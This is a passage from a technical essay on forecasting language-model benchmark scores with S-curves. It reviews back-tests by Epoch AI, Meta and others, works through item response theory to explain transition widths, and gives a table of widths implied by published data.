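
Epoch AI's 2023 study tested the method on 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, covering five orders of magnitude of compute. It fitted S-curves to the models with less loss-equivalent compute and checked the curves against the models with more. Epoch AI preferred curves with few parameters because it had only tens of data points per task.

Predictions of overall scores on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU were off by an average of 6 percentage points across one order of magnitude of compute. The error grew gradually as the gap in compute widened. Predictions based only on weak models were poor, because those models' scores show little sign of a steep rise at higher compute.

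A forecast with a 6-point error can locate the midpoint much more precisely than it can locate saturation. On the four-option test from the first section, with a width of 4 OOM, accuracy rises by 19 points per OOM at the midpoint, so a 6-point error corresponds to about 0.3 OOM of compute. Where the normalised score is 90%, accuracy rises by only 7 points per OOM, so the same error corresponds to nearly 1 OOM.

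Prediction errors varied much more on individual BIG-Bench tasks. Epoch AI could predict performance on over half of them with less than 10% error, but some errors were far larger, particularly on tasks whose preferred metric was multiple choice. The S-curves still predicted clearly better than chance and better than a baseline that used each task's average score. Epoch AI suggests that earlier studies found these tasks unpredictable partly because they looked at too few models.

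### What happened to the BIG-Bench forecast

Epoch AI also extended its curve beyond the data, forecasting that models would pass 80% on BIG-Bench at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of loss-equivalent compute, with about a 90% chance of doing so by 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Six months later, Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) listed two models above 80% on BIG-Bench Hard. Gemini Ultra scored 83.6% and GPT-4 scored 83.1%, while Google's earlier PaLM 2-L scored 77.7%. Epoch AI estimates Gemini Ultra's training compute, with low precision, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, very close to the forecast. But GPT-4 did almost as well with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (from the *Compute-intensive models* table), 0.46 OOM below the forecast. The gap would be at least as large in loss-equivalent compute, which is never more than the compute a model used. OpenAI had released GPT-4 three months before Epoch AI published its forecast, so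 a model able to pass 80% may already have existed.

Prompting could explain the gap. The scores in Google's report come from chain-of-thought prompts with three examples. If the scores behind Epoch AI's curve came mostly from direct answers, the difference in prompts would be large enough to account for it, since chain of thought lowered the midpoint on BIG-Bench Hard by 0.8 OOM in Ruan and colleagues' fits. Shortcuts in the benchmark may also have helped some models. Kazemi and colleagues found that in a task about identifying shapes from drawing commands, the answer was always "triangle" when there were three line commands.

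The forecast was therefore about half an order of magnitude too high, or less if the prompts differed. That is a good result for a curve extended beyond its data, but it is weak evidence about the width, because a steep curve with a late midpoint and a shallow one with an early midpoint can both cross 80% at the same compute.

### The Llama 3 forecast

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a longer extrapolation. Meta forecast the ARC Challenge accuracy of its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It first trained small models with 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP and used the best model size at each compute budget to fit a linear relation between compute and the negative log-likelihood of the correct answers. It then fitted a sigmoid from that likelihood to accuracy. The forecast was only slightly too low.

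The paper describes this as extrapolating over four orders of magnitude. The largest of the small runs is 3.6 OOM below the target, and only the first stage covers that whole distance. Meta also used the Llama 2 models to fit the second stage, and the largest of those took 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, 1.7 OOM below the target. The Llama 2 models had a different tokenizer and training text, so the same sigmoid might not have applied to Llama 3, but the forecast succeeded for this one model on this one benchmark.

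OpenAI made a similar forecast for GPT-4 on the programming test HumanEval. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties*, the company predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate from models trained with about a thousandth of the compute, although performance on some individual problems didn't improve steadily. Lukas Finnveden's extrapolations from GPT-3 and the predictions Ruan and colleagues preregistered can also be checked against later models.

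### Conditions that break the pattern

These successes don't necessarily conflict with the finding of Lourie and colleagues that only 18 of 46 tasks improved predictably, because they tested something narrower than whether an S-curve fits. They counted a task as predictable only if its scores lay close to a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of pretraining loss, such as its exponential. That excludes sudden, S-shaped rises, which they consider hard to extrapolate.

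Their examples also show how easily a trend can change, and one cause is the validation text, which is used to measure loss. On HellaSwag, models trained on two different text collections, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4. When they measured it on programming code, the C4 models did better on HellaSwag even at a worse loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching the validation text reversed which training collection looked better. Plotting scores against compute removes the need to choose a validation text, but the differences between training collections remain.

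A flat graph may mean only that the models tested are too similar. On the yes-or-no test BoolQ, models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters showed no trend, while models from another project, which covered a wider range of losses, showed one. Mistakes in the evaluation may also make a graph flat. Lourie and colleagues excluded the social reasoning test SocialIQA because one software package had the wrong answers in its key.

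Lourie is also the first author of *Small-Scale Experiments*, which finds that poor tuning can hide a scaling law in small models. It uses models with 4 to 34 million parameters, trained with different hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. Testing 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size was too few to fit a reliable scaling law for loss. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it accurately predicted the loss of larger models, up to 268 million parameters. Larger models are easier to tune. The share of settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

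If poor tuning also lowers small models' benchmark scores, it will pull down the bottom of the curve and make the rise look too steep. Even with better tuning, long extrapolations aren't safe, because small errors in the fitted loss grow with the distance extrapolated.

### What a learned predictor says about the sigmoid

Hu and colleagues' neural network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. They trained the network on 144 runs covering six model sizes, from 90 million to 1 billion parameters, and 24 text collections. They then tested both methods on new runs, including Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model that isn't a pure transformer. On these unfamiliar models, the logistic curves' errors were about four times as large as on repeat runs of familiar ones.

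On some benchmarks, the logistic did only slightly better than always predicting the average accuracy from the training data. On MMLU, its average error was 3.6 points, compared with 3.9 for that constant prediction. On HellaSwag, the average error was 4.0 points for the logistic, 6.6 for the constant prediction and 0.5 for the network.

This is good evidence against using one logistic curve per task for every training run, but weaker evidence against the S-shape itself, because only the network was given the accuracy scores from the first fifth of each new run. The logistic could not adjust for a run that was scoring better or worse than usual for its loss. On ARC Easy, for example, it predicted scores that were too high for a 150-million-parameter model and too low for one with 1 billion. A separate offset for each run, estimated from its early scores, might have corrected much of that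 error.

Hu and colleagues also tested a network given early accuracy scores but no losses, and it achieved about 90% of the improvement. They attribute this share to replacing the fixed formula with a network trained on accuracy records. But the change gave the predictor both a more flexible curve and access to the run's own history, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. A fairer test of the sigmoid would give both methods the same early scores.

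The network's uncertainty estimates are also better, and its 80% prediction intervals contained 77.6% of the true scores. But it can't replace the logistic for measuring width, because it has no floor, midpoint or ceiling from which to calculate a transition, and going from the first fifth of a run to its end is a fivefold increase in compute, or 0.7 OOM.

Better inputs can improve a forecast without a neural network. Patel and colleagues used 80 statistics to measure how well OLMo-3-7B predicted each token of worked solutions. For each benchmark, they chose the statistic that extrapolated best from the first half of the fitted checkpoints to the second, then used it to predict accuracy. The average error on ten benchmarks was 2.4 points, compared with 5.5 for a sigmoid in log training steps. The sigmoid's error varied widely across benchmarks. It was almost zero on OpenBookQA, a science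 test, and 12.9 points on CommonsenseQA.

### Why the results differ

The tests above cover very different distances and kinds of score.

| Test | Distance beyond the fit (OOM) | Scores predicted | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, S-curve | 1 | Overall BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU | 6 points |
| *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, direct power law | Up to 0.8 | 12 benchmarks, one recipe | 1.5–2 points |
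| Patel and colleagues, sigmoid in log steps | 1.2 | Ten benchmarks, one training run | 5.5 points |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, two-stage fit | 3.6 for likelihood, 1.7 for accuracy | ARC Challenge | Slightly too low |

Most of the good results come from short extrapolations. The first three tests reach at most 1.2 OOM beyond the fit, less than a third of a 4-OOM transition. Some successful tests don't extrapolate in compute at all. When Zhang and colleagues checked their curves against later models, they used only the compute range that both periods shared. Their results show that a curve can stay accurate for a few months, but not that it holds for larger models.

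Averaging over tasks also helps, because some errors cancel out. If predictions for 23 tasks were each off by 10 points in random directions, their average would be off by about 2. But a better training recipe raises scores on many tasks at once, so the errors it causes remain in the average. This may be why Epoch AI's error for whole benchmarks was still 6 points.

How well a fit predicts larger models' scores also depends on whether the smaller models' scores have started to rise. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties* left out runs near chance, and found that predictions became reliable only above an amount of compute that differed between tasks. Meta avoided part of this problem by starting from the likelihood of correct answers, which can improve while accuracy is still at chance. In many of the tasks Lourie and colleagues studied, small models showed no usable trend in accuracy.

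Back-tests therefore support predicting an overall score about one order of magnitude of training compute ahead, once the score has clearly begun to rise. They give much less support for estimating how many orders of magnitude the full rise from chance to saturation takes when most of that rise is outside the range of the data.

### A checklist for judging a published curve

- Find the strongest model in the fit and its normalised score. If it is below 50%, the upper half of the width comes from the formula.
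- Check that the hidden models have more compute than all the fitted ones. If they all come from one developer, a good recipe can look like a bad curve, and the reverse.
- Compare the distance covered by the back-test with the distance covered by the claim. A successful test over 0.5 OOM is weak support for a width of 5 OOM.
- Look for choices made after seeing the hidden scores, such as the type of curve, the ceiling or the cutoff for leaving out weak models.
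- Compare the predictions with a simple baseline, such as repeating the best visible score. When the hidden models are close to the ceiling, almost any rising curve will do well.
- Ask for the largest errors as well as the average, and whether the misses are all in one direction.
- Refit the curve with the hidden models included, then with a second type of curve. A width that changes a lot in either case needs a wide interval.
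- Make sure the prompt and scoring rule are the same for small and large models. If the small models were trained for the study, check how many hyperparameter settings the researchers tried.

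## Why a whole benchmark rises more slowly than its questions

A benchmark score is an average over questions, and models don't learn to answer all of them at the same level of training compute. Suppose each question has a compute threshold below which models always get it wrong and above which they always get it right. A model's score is then the share of thresholds it has passed, so the benchmark's curve is the cumulative distribution of the thresholds. If a tenth of them lie below 10²¹ FLOP and nine tenths below 10²⁵, the benchmark has a transition width of 4 OOM, even though each question switches from wrong to right at a single level of compute.

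Models usually master real questions less abruptly, so a benchmark's width depends on both how gradually they master each question and how widely the questions vary in difficulty.

### Item response theory

Item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse tests taken by people, separates these two effects. It calls a question an item and gives the chance of a correct answer as

P = σ(a(θ − b))

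Here θ is the test taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, which is how sharply the item separates weak test takers from strong ones. This is the two-parameter model. The one-parameter version, also called the Rasch model, sets a to 1 for every item. On a multiple-choice test, P is the score after correcting for guessing.

Ho and colleagues use a formula of the same form for whole benchmarks, and they relate ability to training compute in the same way. If θ = mz + c, where z is the log₁₀ of training compute, each item has a logistic curve with steepness β = am and midpoint z₀ = (b − c)/m.

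If ability rises by 2 units per OOM and an item has a discrimination of 2, its curve has a β of 4 and a width of 1.1 OOM. If the items' difficulties have a standard deviation of 3 units, their midpoints have a standard deviation of 1.5 OOM.

### Adding the variances

An item's curve rises from 0 to 1 like a cumulative probability distribution, so it also has a standard deviation. For a logistic curve, the standard deviation is π/(β√3), or 0.413 times the width, so an item 1.1 OOM wide has a standard deviation of 0.45 OOM.

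The benchmark's curve is the average of the item curves, and its variance is a simple sum:

benchmark variance = average item variance + variance of the midpoints

If the midpoints have a standard deviation of 1.5 OOM, the benchmark's is √(0.45² + 1.5²) = 1.57 OOM. If the midpoints are also normally distributed, the 10%-to-90% width is about 2.56 standard deviations, or 4.0 OOM. The next table repeats the calculation for other midpoint spreads, with every item 1.1 OOM wide.

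| Standard deviation of the midpoints (OOM) | Standard deviation of the benchmark (OOM) | Benchmark width (OOM) | Share of variance due to difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 1.1 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 1.4 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 1.7 | 55% |
| 1.0 | 1.10 | 2.8 | 83% |
| 1.5 | 1.57 | 4.0 | 92% |
| 2.0 | 2.05 | 5.3 | 95% |

The items are equally steep in every row. When their difficulties have a spread of 0.3 OOM, the benchmark needs a little over 20 times as much compute to go from 10% to 90%. With a spread of 1.5 OOM, it needs 10,000 times as much. Ho and colleagues likewise interpret a benchmark's slope as a measure of how much its tasks vary in difficulty.

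The width of a varied benchmark is weak evidence of how steep its items are. In the row with a spread of 1.5 OOM, the benchmark would narrow only from 4.0 to 3.8 OOM if each item switched instantly, and would widen to 5.1 OOM if each item were three times as wide.

The sum of variances is exact for any mixture of rising, symmetric item curves, even if hard items are steeper than easy ones. Only converting it into a 10%-to-90% width assumes that the midpoints are roughly normally distributed.

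### Measured difficulties

*Item Response Scaling Laws* applies this theory to 6,612 checkpoints of models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 mixtures of text. The checkpoints answered 37,682 questions from ten multiple-choice benchmarks. On all ten, estimated ability rose in a nearly straight line with log compute.

The paper also tests whether hard questions follow the same pattern as easy ones at higher compute. It divides each benchmark into an easy and a hard part, estimates the models' abilities from the easy part alone, and uses them to predict the curve for the hard part. The predictions were generally close. Abilities measured on ARC Easy also predicted the curve for ARC Challenge, and the ability estimates from the two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.99. Estimating the difficulty of the hard questions still required other models' answers to them, so the method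 can't forecast results on a new benchmark that no model has answered yet.

The standard deviation of difficulty, in units of ability, was 0.19 on BoolQ, 0.29 on HellaSwag and 0.55 on ARC Challenge. Dividing by m converts these figures to OOM. An item with a discrimination of 1 has a standard deviation of 1.81 on the same ability scale, so even the spread on ARC Challenge would make the benchmark less than 5% wider than its items. Unless typical discriminations are well above 1, most of the width in these data comes from items that rise gradually.

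The choice of score probably explains much of this. These fits use the probability that a model gives to the correct option, which can change much more gradually than the model's chosen answer. Differences in difficulty between questions should account for more of the width when each answer is scored only as right or wrong.

BoolQ and HellaSwag also show that having questions of similar difficulty doesn't guarantee a fast rise. The method could not forecast which text mixture would produce the best 1-billion-parameter model on either benchmark, and the paper attributes this to their lack of variety. But a test with equally difficult questions should be more informative about models near that difficulty. Low discrimination is the likelier explanation, and it would make the whole benchmark rise slowly.

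### Forecasting groups of questions separately

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, use the differences between questions to improve forecasts. They trained nine models with 122 million to 70 billion parameters and tried to predict the largest one's scores from the other eight. Each smaller model answered every question 100 times, giving the question a list of eight pass rates. An algorithm then grouped questions with similar lists, and each group got its own curve:

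accuracy = g + (1 − g) × e^(−aC^(−b) − c)

This is the direct power law for −ln Q with two additions, a guessing score g and a constant c that lowers the ceiling.

Grouping questions by difficulty helps because a success rate is e^(−loss), and converting the average loss to a success rate doesn't give the average success rate. Suppose a model has losses of 0.1 and 4 on two questions. It succeeds on 90% of attempts at the first and 2% at the second, an average of 46%. Its average loss is 2.05, which corresponds to a success rate of only 13%. The difference is small when the questions in a group are about equally hard.

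Xu and colleagues dropped groups whose scores barely grew or whose fitted ceilings were too low. They forecast scores for the remaining groups, then used a smooth curve calibrated on existing models to convert the result into a score for the whole benchmark. On eight benchmarks, these forecasts had an average error of 1.55 percentage points and a largest error of 2.68. The best method without grouping, a single exponential curve per benchmark, had an average error of 3.10 points and a largest error of 6.00.

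The average error depended heavily on the grouping algorithm. With standard K-means, it was 3.06 points, almost the same as without groups. Xu and colleagues compared five algorithms on the same 70-billion-parameter model they were trying to predict, so the best algorithm's advantage may be partly luck. On a model with a different architecture, their method's average error was 3.11 points, compared with 3.95 for the single curve.

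Their results also show that question behaviour varies a lot between benchmarks. About 4% of MMLU-Pro questions fitted into no group, compared with 34% in BIG-Bench Hard. Removing these questions and the unusable groups left 94% of MMLU-Pro but only 53% of BIG-Bench Hard.

Hu, Liu and colleagues used repeated sampling, which can detect very low success rates, and fitted a separate curve to each question. The questions started at different success rates and improved at different speeds. Most followed the expected formula, but some did not. In three of four tests, adding up the separate curves gave better forecasts than fitting one curve to the whole set. The single curve's forecasts in those three tests were off by 9% to 21% of the true success rate. In the fourth test, on guessing film titles from emoji, the single curve did better.

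### Steep, gradual and erratic questions

*Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured the transitions of individual questions directly. Six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, answered each question 20 times. The paper fitted a line that could not fall to the results for each question, then measured how much of the range of models the middle half of the rise took up.

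On PopQA and TriviaQA, two tests of factual knowledge, questions that improved tended to do so over a short part of the range. The rises on GPQA were the most gradual. The study can't give these widths in OOM of training compute, because it spaces the models equally in order of score. It also can't measure very steep rises, because it records a question that switches instantly between two neighbouring models as taking half a step. Neighbouring models differ by 0.24 to 0.45 OOM in parameters.

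On PopQA, 62% of the fitted lines were flat, meaning those questions had no measurable rise. Even the largest model answered only 28% of the questions correctly, so most of the flat ones were probably too hard for all six models. Their midpoints, if they have any, lie beyond the data, so the full benchmark could span a much wider range of compute than the observed part suggests.

Other questions were erratic, with success rates that fell from one model to a better one by more than sampling noise would explain. A statistical test for such drops flagged 8% of questions on MATH, 9% on GSM8K, 32% on MMLU and 56% on GPQA. The test should flag about 5% or fewer by mistake, so chance can't account for the high rates on MMLU and GPQA.

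Bad answer keys cause some of these reversals. In one GSM8K question, someone staples 30 reports every 15 minutes from 8:00 AM to 11:00 PM. The correct total is 1,800, but the answer key lists 360, which counts only three hours. The second-smallest model answered 360 in 19 of 20 attempts, while the three largest answered 1,800 every time and scored zero. Other reversals may occur because weak models tend to choose certain answer letters.

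Similar differences appear in a larger set of models. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) sorts 66 models into six groups by their scores on the rest of MMLU and plots their accuracy on single questions. On one question, accuracy rises steadily with overall score, with a correlation of 0.84. On two others, the correlation is near zero or negative, and some strong models do worse than weak ones.

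Randomness in training adds more noise. To account for this, *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) trained ten copies of each model from different random starting points and fine-tuned each copy five times. It still found questions on which larger models did worse. It also found that questions with larger accuracy gains from the mini to the medium model tended to have larger gains from the medium to the large one. If every question switched from wrong to right in a single step, those that switched early would have no room to improve later. The correlation therefore suggests that accuracy on at least some questions rises gradually when averaged over many training runs.

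A smooth accuracy curve can hide reversals on individual questions, even when the model stays fixed. In *Stable Curves, Unstable Items* (2026), the accuracy of five video models mostly rose and then levelled off as they received more input, but in every matched comparison the larger input turned some correct answers into wrong ones.

### How benchmark builders change the width

Builders often test candidate questions on an existing model and remove the ones it gets right. Suppose each question switches instantly from wrong to right at some threshold of training compute, and the thresholds have a mean of 10²³ FLOP and a standard deviation of 1.5 OOM. Before filtering, scores go from 10% at 10²¹·¹ FLOP to 90% at 10²⁴·⁹, a width of 3.8 OOM. If the builder removes every question that a 10²³-FLOP model can answer, scores go from 10% at 10²³·² FLOP to 90% at 10²⁵·⁵. Removing the questions with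 the lowest thresholds therefore reduces the width to 2.3 OOM.

The filter also makes the old model look worse than it is. The model scores zero on the new benchmark because the filter removed every question it answered correctly, but with questions 1.1 OOM wide, some of its misses were bad luck. On a second, independent attempt at the remaining questions, it would score about 13%. Using the zero as a data point therefore makes the start of the curve too steep.

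Removing easy questions from an older benchmark has a similar effect. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports that a large share of 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro were very easy for 72 models released after June 2024. Without those questions, the same models' scores would start rising at a higher level of training compute and would rise over a narrower range of it.

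Adding harder questions widens the curve. The benchmark in the table with a width of 1.4 OOM would widen to 3.9 OOM if its builder added an equal number of questions that need 1,000 times the compute. The combined curve would have two fast rises with a plateau at 50% between them. A single logistic would fit neither the rises nor the plateau.

With more than two kinds of question, even the plateau can disappear. Suppose a benchmark tests ten skills equally, with midpoints 0.5 OOM apart, and each skill goes from 10% to 90% over 0.5 OOM, which is roughly a tripling of compute. The total score then takes 4.0 OOM to go from 10% to 90%, gaining about 20 points with each tenfold increase in compute. The total can therefore rise steadily even when the particular skills a forecaster may care about change suddenly.

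### If ability has more than one dimension

The formulas so far give each model a single ability, although a model may be good at programming and poor at reading maps. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this simplification. Their method underestimates some of Anthropic's Claude models on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and overestimates several on GeoBench, a test involving images.

A benchmark can also measure several things at once. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* finds four main patterns in models' results on MMLU-Pro, and these patterns appear to reflect kinds of reasoning more than school subjects. It also finds that 1,000 deduction puzzles about which animal another animal fears fall into three clusters. The clusters largely match the correct answers, such as "wolf" or "sheep", so part of the score may measure which animals a model tends to name.

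Several abilities don't invalidate the sum of variances within one model family. If ability k follows θₖ = mₖz + cₖ, and a question depends on it with weight aₖ, then

log-odds of a correct answer = Σ aₖθₖ − b = (Σ aₖmₖ)z + constant

This is still a straight line in log compute. Each question keeps its own midpoint and steepness, and the benchmark's curve is still the average of the question curves.

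A training recipe that favours programming raises the starting level cₖ for that ability, so models in that family master programming questions with less compute, and the order in which they master the benchmark's questions changes. A question's difficulty in OOM therefore depends on the recipe as well as the question, and difficulties measured on one family may give the wrong width for another. Pooling families can also flatten the curve of a single question, as it does for a whole benchmark.

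*CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much a single ability score misses in programming. It uses results from 66 models on 1,055 competition problems that people had labelled easy, medium or hard. It estimates each model's ability from the easy and medium problems, then compares the model's predicted and actual results on the hard ones. Models released from September 2024 onwards did better than predicted by about 0.40 in log-odds, enough to raise a success rate from 18% to 25%. In the Rasch model, ability must rise by 4.39 log-odds to take the success rate on a single problem from 10% to 90%, and the discrepancy is less than a tenth of that.

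On tasks that the evaluation group METR orders by how long they take people, recent gains seem to have moved towards harder tasks. Meng and colleagues found that a Rasch model with a single rising ability largely reproduces this shift, because easy tasks near the ceiling have little room left to improve. However, their data could not determine the discrimination of the programming problems, which is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. When they estimated the discrimination of each difficulty level together with the extra gain on hard problems, the sign of the gain depended on where the fitting program started, so they had to fix the discrimination at a range of values instead.

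Even within one model family, ability may not rise in a straight line. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) measures 18 abilities in LLaMA models and in Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and finds that gains shrink beyond a certain model size. If the same happens with training compute, the upper part of a benchmark's curve will span more orders of magnitude than the lower part, even if its questions are spread evenly in difficulty.

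## Widths implied by published data

Researchers who study benchmark curves usually publish scores, fitted slopes or the number of points gained per tenfold increase in compute, but rarely a transition width. The table below gives 10%-to-90% widths, in orders of magnitude (OOM), for 12 benchmarks. All the widths are calculated, because none appears in the sources, and the last column gives the published figure behind each one.

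Some rows use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives ECI slopes for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming on unusual data. Another Epoch AI dataset lists ECI values alongside scores on GSM8K, FrontierMath and a mock AIME.

| Benchmark | Models | Axis | Floor and ceiling | β per OOM | Width (OOM) | Both ends observed? | Calculated from |
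|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Base models, chain of thought | Llama-2-equivalent compute | 0–100% | 2.04 | 2.2 | No | Slope, Ruan and colleagues |
| GSM8K | LLaMA, four sizes | Training compute | 0–100% | 2.01 | 2.2 | Lower end, nearly | Scores, Epoch AI |
| GSM8K | Llama 2, four sizes | Training compute | 0–100% | 2.20 | 2.0 | No | Scores, Epoch AI |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Coder, six sizes | Parameters | 0–100% | 1.60 | 2.7 | Upper end only | Scores, Epoch AI |
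| BIG-Bench Hard | Base models, chain of thought | Llama-2-equivalent compute | Chance–100% | 1.6 | 2.7 | No | Slope, Ruan and colleagues |
| BIG-Bench Hard | PaLM 2, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra | Training compute | 25–100% | 0.51 | 8.7 | No | Scores, *Gemini* |
| MMLU | GPT-3, two largest sizes | Training compute | 25–95% | 2.87 | 1.5 | Lower end only | Scores, Hendrycks and colleagues |
| MMLU | Gopher and Chinchilla | Loss-equivalent compute | 25–95% | 0.76 | 5.8 | No | Scores, Hoffmann and colleagues |
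| MMLU-Pro | Major developers, below the median | Training compute | Chance–100% | 1.10 | 4.0 | No | Slope, Mertens and colleagues |
| MMLU-Pro | Major developers, above the median | Training compute | Chance–100% | 0.47 | 9.3 | No | Slope, Mertens and colleagues |
| HellaSwag | One training recipe | Training compute | Chance–100% | Not logistic | 4.7 | No | Power law, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties* |
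| HellaSwag | Model ladder | Training compute | 26–99% | Not logistic | 5.9 | No | Equations, Bhagia and colleagues |
| GPQA Diamond | Models above 10²⁴ FLOP | Training compute | 25–100% | 0.64 | 6.9 | No | Average slope, Epoch AI |
| MATH Level 5 | Many developers | Training compute | 0–100% | 0.68 | 6.5 | No | Average slope, Epoch AI |
| WinoGrande | Many developers | Capability, converted | 0–100% | 0.39 | 11.4 | No | Slope, Ho and colleagues |
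| WeirdML | Many developers | ECI, converted | 0–100% | 0.74 | 6.0 | Unclear | Slope, Epoch AI |
| ARC-AGI | Many developers | ECI, converted | 0–100% | 1.9 | 2.3 | Unclear | Slope, Epoch AI |
| Mock AIME | Many developers | ECI, converted | 0–100% | Read off directly | 2.2 | Yes | Scores, Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, old version | Many developers | ECI, converted | 0–57% | 1.6 | 2.7 | Lower end only | Scores, Epoch AI |

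The widths range from 1.5 orders of magnitude for MMLU to 11.4 for WinoGrande, but both figures are weakly supported. The MMLU figure depends on a model that scored one point above chance, and the WinoGrande figure comes from a curve with the wrong floor.

### GSM8K within single families

The GSM8K rows are the most trustworthy, because each of the three rows based on scores uses a single model family. The four LLaMA models scored 11%, 21%, 44% and 54%. The two smaller ones trained on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion, and the family spans 1.1 OOM of training compute. A least-squares line through the log-odds of these scores has a slope of 2.01 per OOM. The Llama 2 models, which scored 17%, 34%, 42% and 70%, give a slope of 2.20. Both slopes are close to the 2.04 that Ruan and colleagues found with a different method.

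Qwen2.5-Coder reaches the top of the curve, which neither Llama family does. Its six models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, scored from 35% to 91%. If all six trained on the same amount of text, training compute is proportional to parameter count and the width is 2.7 OOM. Interpolating between neighbouring models gives a distance of 1.4 OOM from 50% to 90%, so the upper half needs no extrapolation. If the ceiling is 97% instead of 100%, the width falls to 2.4 OOM. However, Ho and colleagues class Qwen2.5 models as distilled, and distillation can help small models more than large ones, which would make the curve too flat.

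### Finnveden's extrapolations from GPT-3

Lukas Finnveden projected benchmark curves towards saturation and checked the projections against new models for three years. The series starts with *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), which uses the scores of eight GPT-3 models given a few solved examples in the prompt. Finnveden sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories, including translation, reading comprehension, common sense, arithmetic and unscrambling words. For each category, Finnveden set the bottom of the range at chance and guessed the maximum, usually placing it about 5 points above human performance.

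Finnveden put the logarithm of loss on held-out text on the horizontal axis. Model size would have been misleading because OpenAI trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens. That was more than was efficient for the small models, and it made them unusually good for their size. Finnveden converted loss into compute with a scaling law from Kaplan and colleagues. Another set of constants from the same paper would have raised the final compute estimates by a factor of two to five, or 0.3 to 0.7 OOM.

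Scores in most categories improved at similar rates, and their trends looked roughly straight over the range of the data. Scores on arithmetic and unscrambling stayed flat and then rose fast. Scores on ANLI, whose questions people wrote to fool language models, had barely begun to rise at the largest size. Finnveden fitted both straight lines and sigmoids and considered the sigmoids the better median guess, but suspected they would underestimate progress somewhat.

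Finnveden concluded that near-optimal performance would take at least 3 orders of magnitude more training compute than GPT-3, and more likely 5 to 6. Finnveden published no slopes, so there is no exact width to compare with the table. But if GPT-3 was already partway from chance to saturation, another 5 to 6 orders of magnitude would make the transition wider than most in the table.

*PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022) compared Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens, with sigmoids fitted only to GPT-3. PaLM's average was on the trend. It scored above the curve for the language-understanding suite SuperGLUE, on the curves for common sense and reading, and below those for question answering, sentence completion and pronoun resolution. Finnveden gave the average little weight because the categories were weighted arbitrarily. Being on trend was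 also slightly disappointing, since PaLM came two years after GPT-3 and should have benefited from better methods.

In 2023 Finnveden added PaLM 2 and GPT-4. Google had not disclosed PaLM 2's size, so Finnveden estimated its training compute at 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP from figures leaked to the press, 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens. Its average score was consistent with training compute between 3.9 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI had reported GPT-4's results on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks. GPT-4 scored above the curve for ARC Challenge, on the curve for HellaSwag, and below the curves for WinoGrande and the reading test DROP. Its average was again on trend.

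These checks reach 0.9, 1.4 and 1.8 OOM beyond GPT-3 in raw compute. They support the average slope over that range, but they don't test the last part of the rise, where the estimate of 5 to 6 OOM came from. GPT-4 was close to saturating its four benchmarks with less than 2 OOM more compute than GPT-3, which is sooner than the 2020 estimate for the average of all categories.

### From Kaplan's to Hoffmann's scaling law

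The 2023 update also replaced the compute axis, using the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues instead of the one Finnveden used in 2020. Under the older law, most of any extra compute should go into model size, while under the newer one, more of it should go into training text. Models trained according to the newer law need less compute to reach a given performance, so that law predicts faster progress even with the same scores.

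A rough calculation shows how much this narrows a width. Under the 2020 law, tenfold compute goes into about 3.8 times as many parameters and 2.7 times as many tokens. Starting from GPT-3, these increases lower the loss predicted by the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues by the same amount as 0.87 OOM of compute that is well divided between parameters and tokens. Each further tenfold increase has less effect because the shortage of text gets worse. Five OOM divided according to the 2020 law are equivalent to about 4.2 well-divided OOM, and six are equivalent to about 5.0.

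Changing the axis therefore shortens a long extrapolation by about a sixth. It also moves the starting point, because GPT-3 used about three times the compute needed to reach its predicted loss.

The two laws use losses that are not directly comparable, so Finnveden placed the GPT-3 models on the new axis indirectly, by first finding the smallest model and amount of text that would have reached each model's reported loss under the old law. Putting the models' actual sizes and token counts into the new law gives nearly the same answer around 10^21.5 FLOP, but the two methods differ by a factor of about 4 (0.6 OOM) for the smallest model and 1.6 (0.2 OOM) for the largest. The models span about 3 OOM, so differences of this size could noticeably change a fitted width.

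From the revised graph, which included GPT-3 and PaLM, Finnveden estimated that 90% was about 1 OOM away and 95% about 3 OOM away. A single logistic curve that took 2 OOM to rise from 90% to 95% would be 12 OOM wide. An average of 11 categories need not be that wide, because its last few percentage points come mostly from the slowest categories.

### MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard

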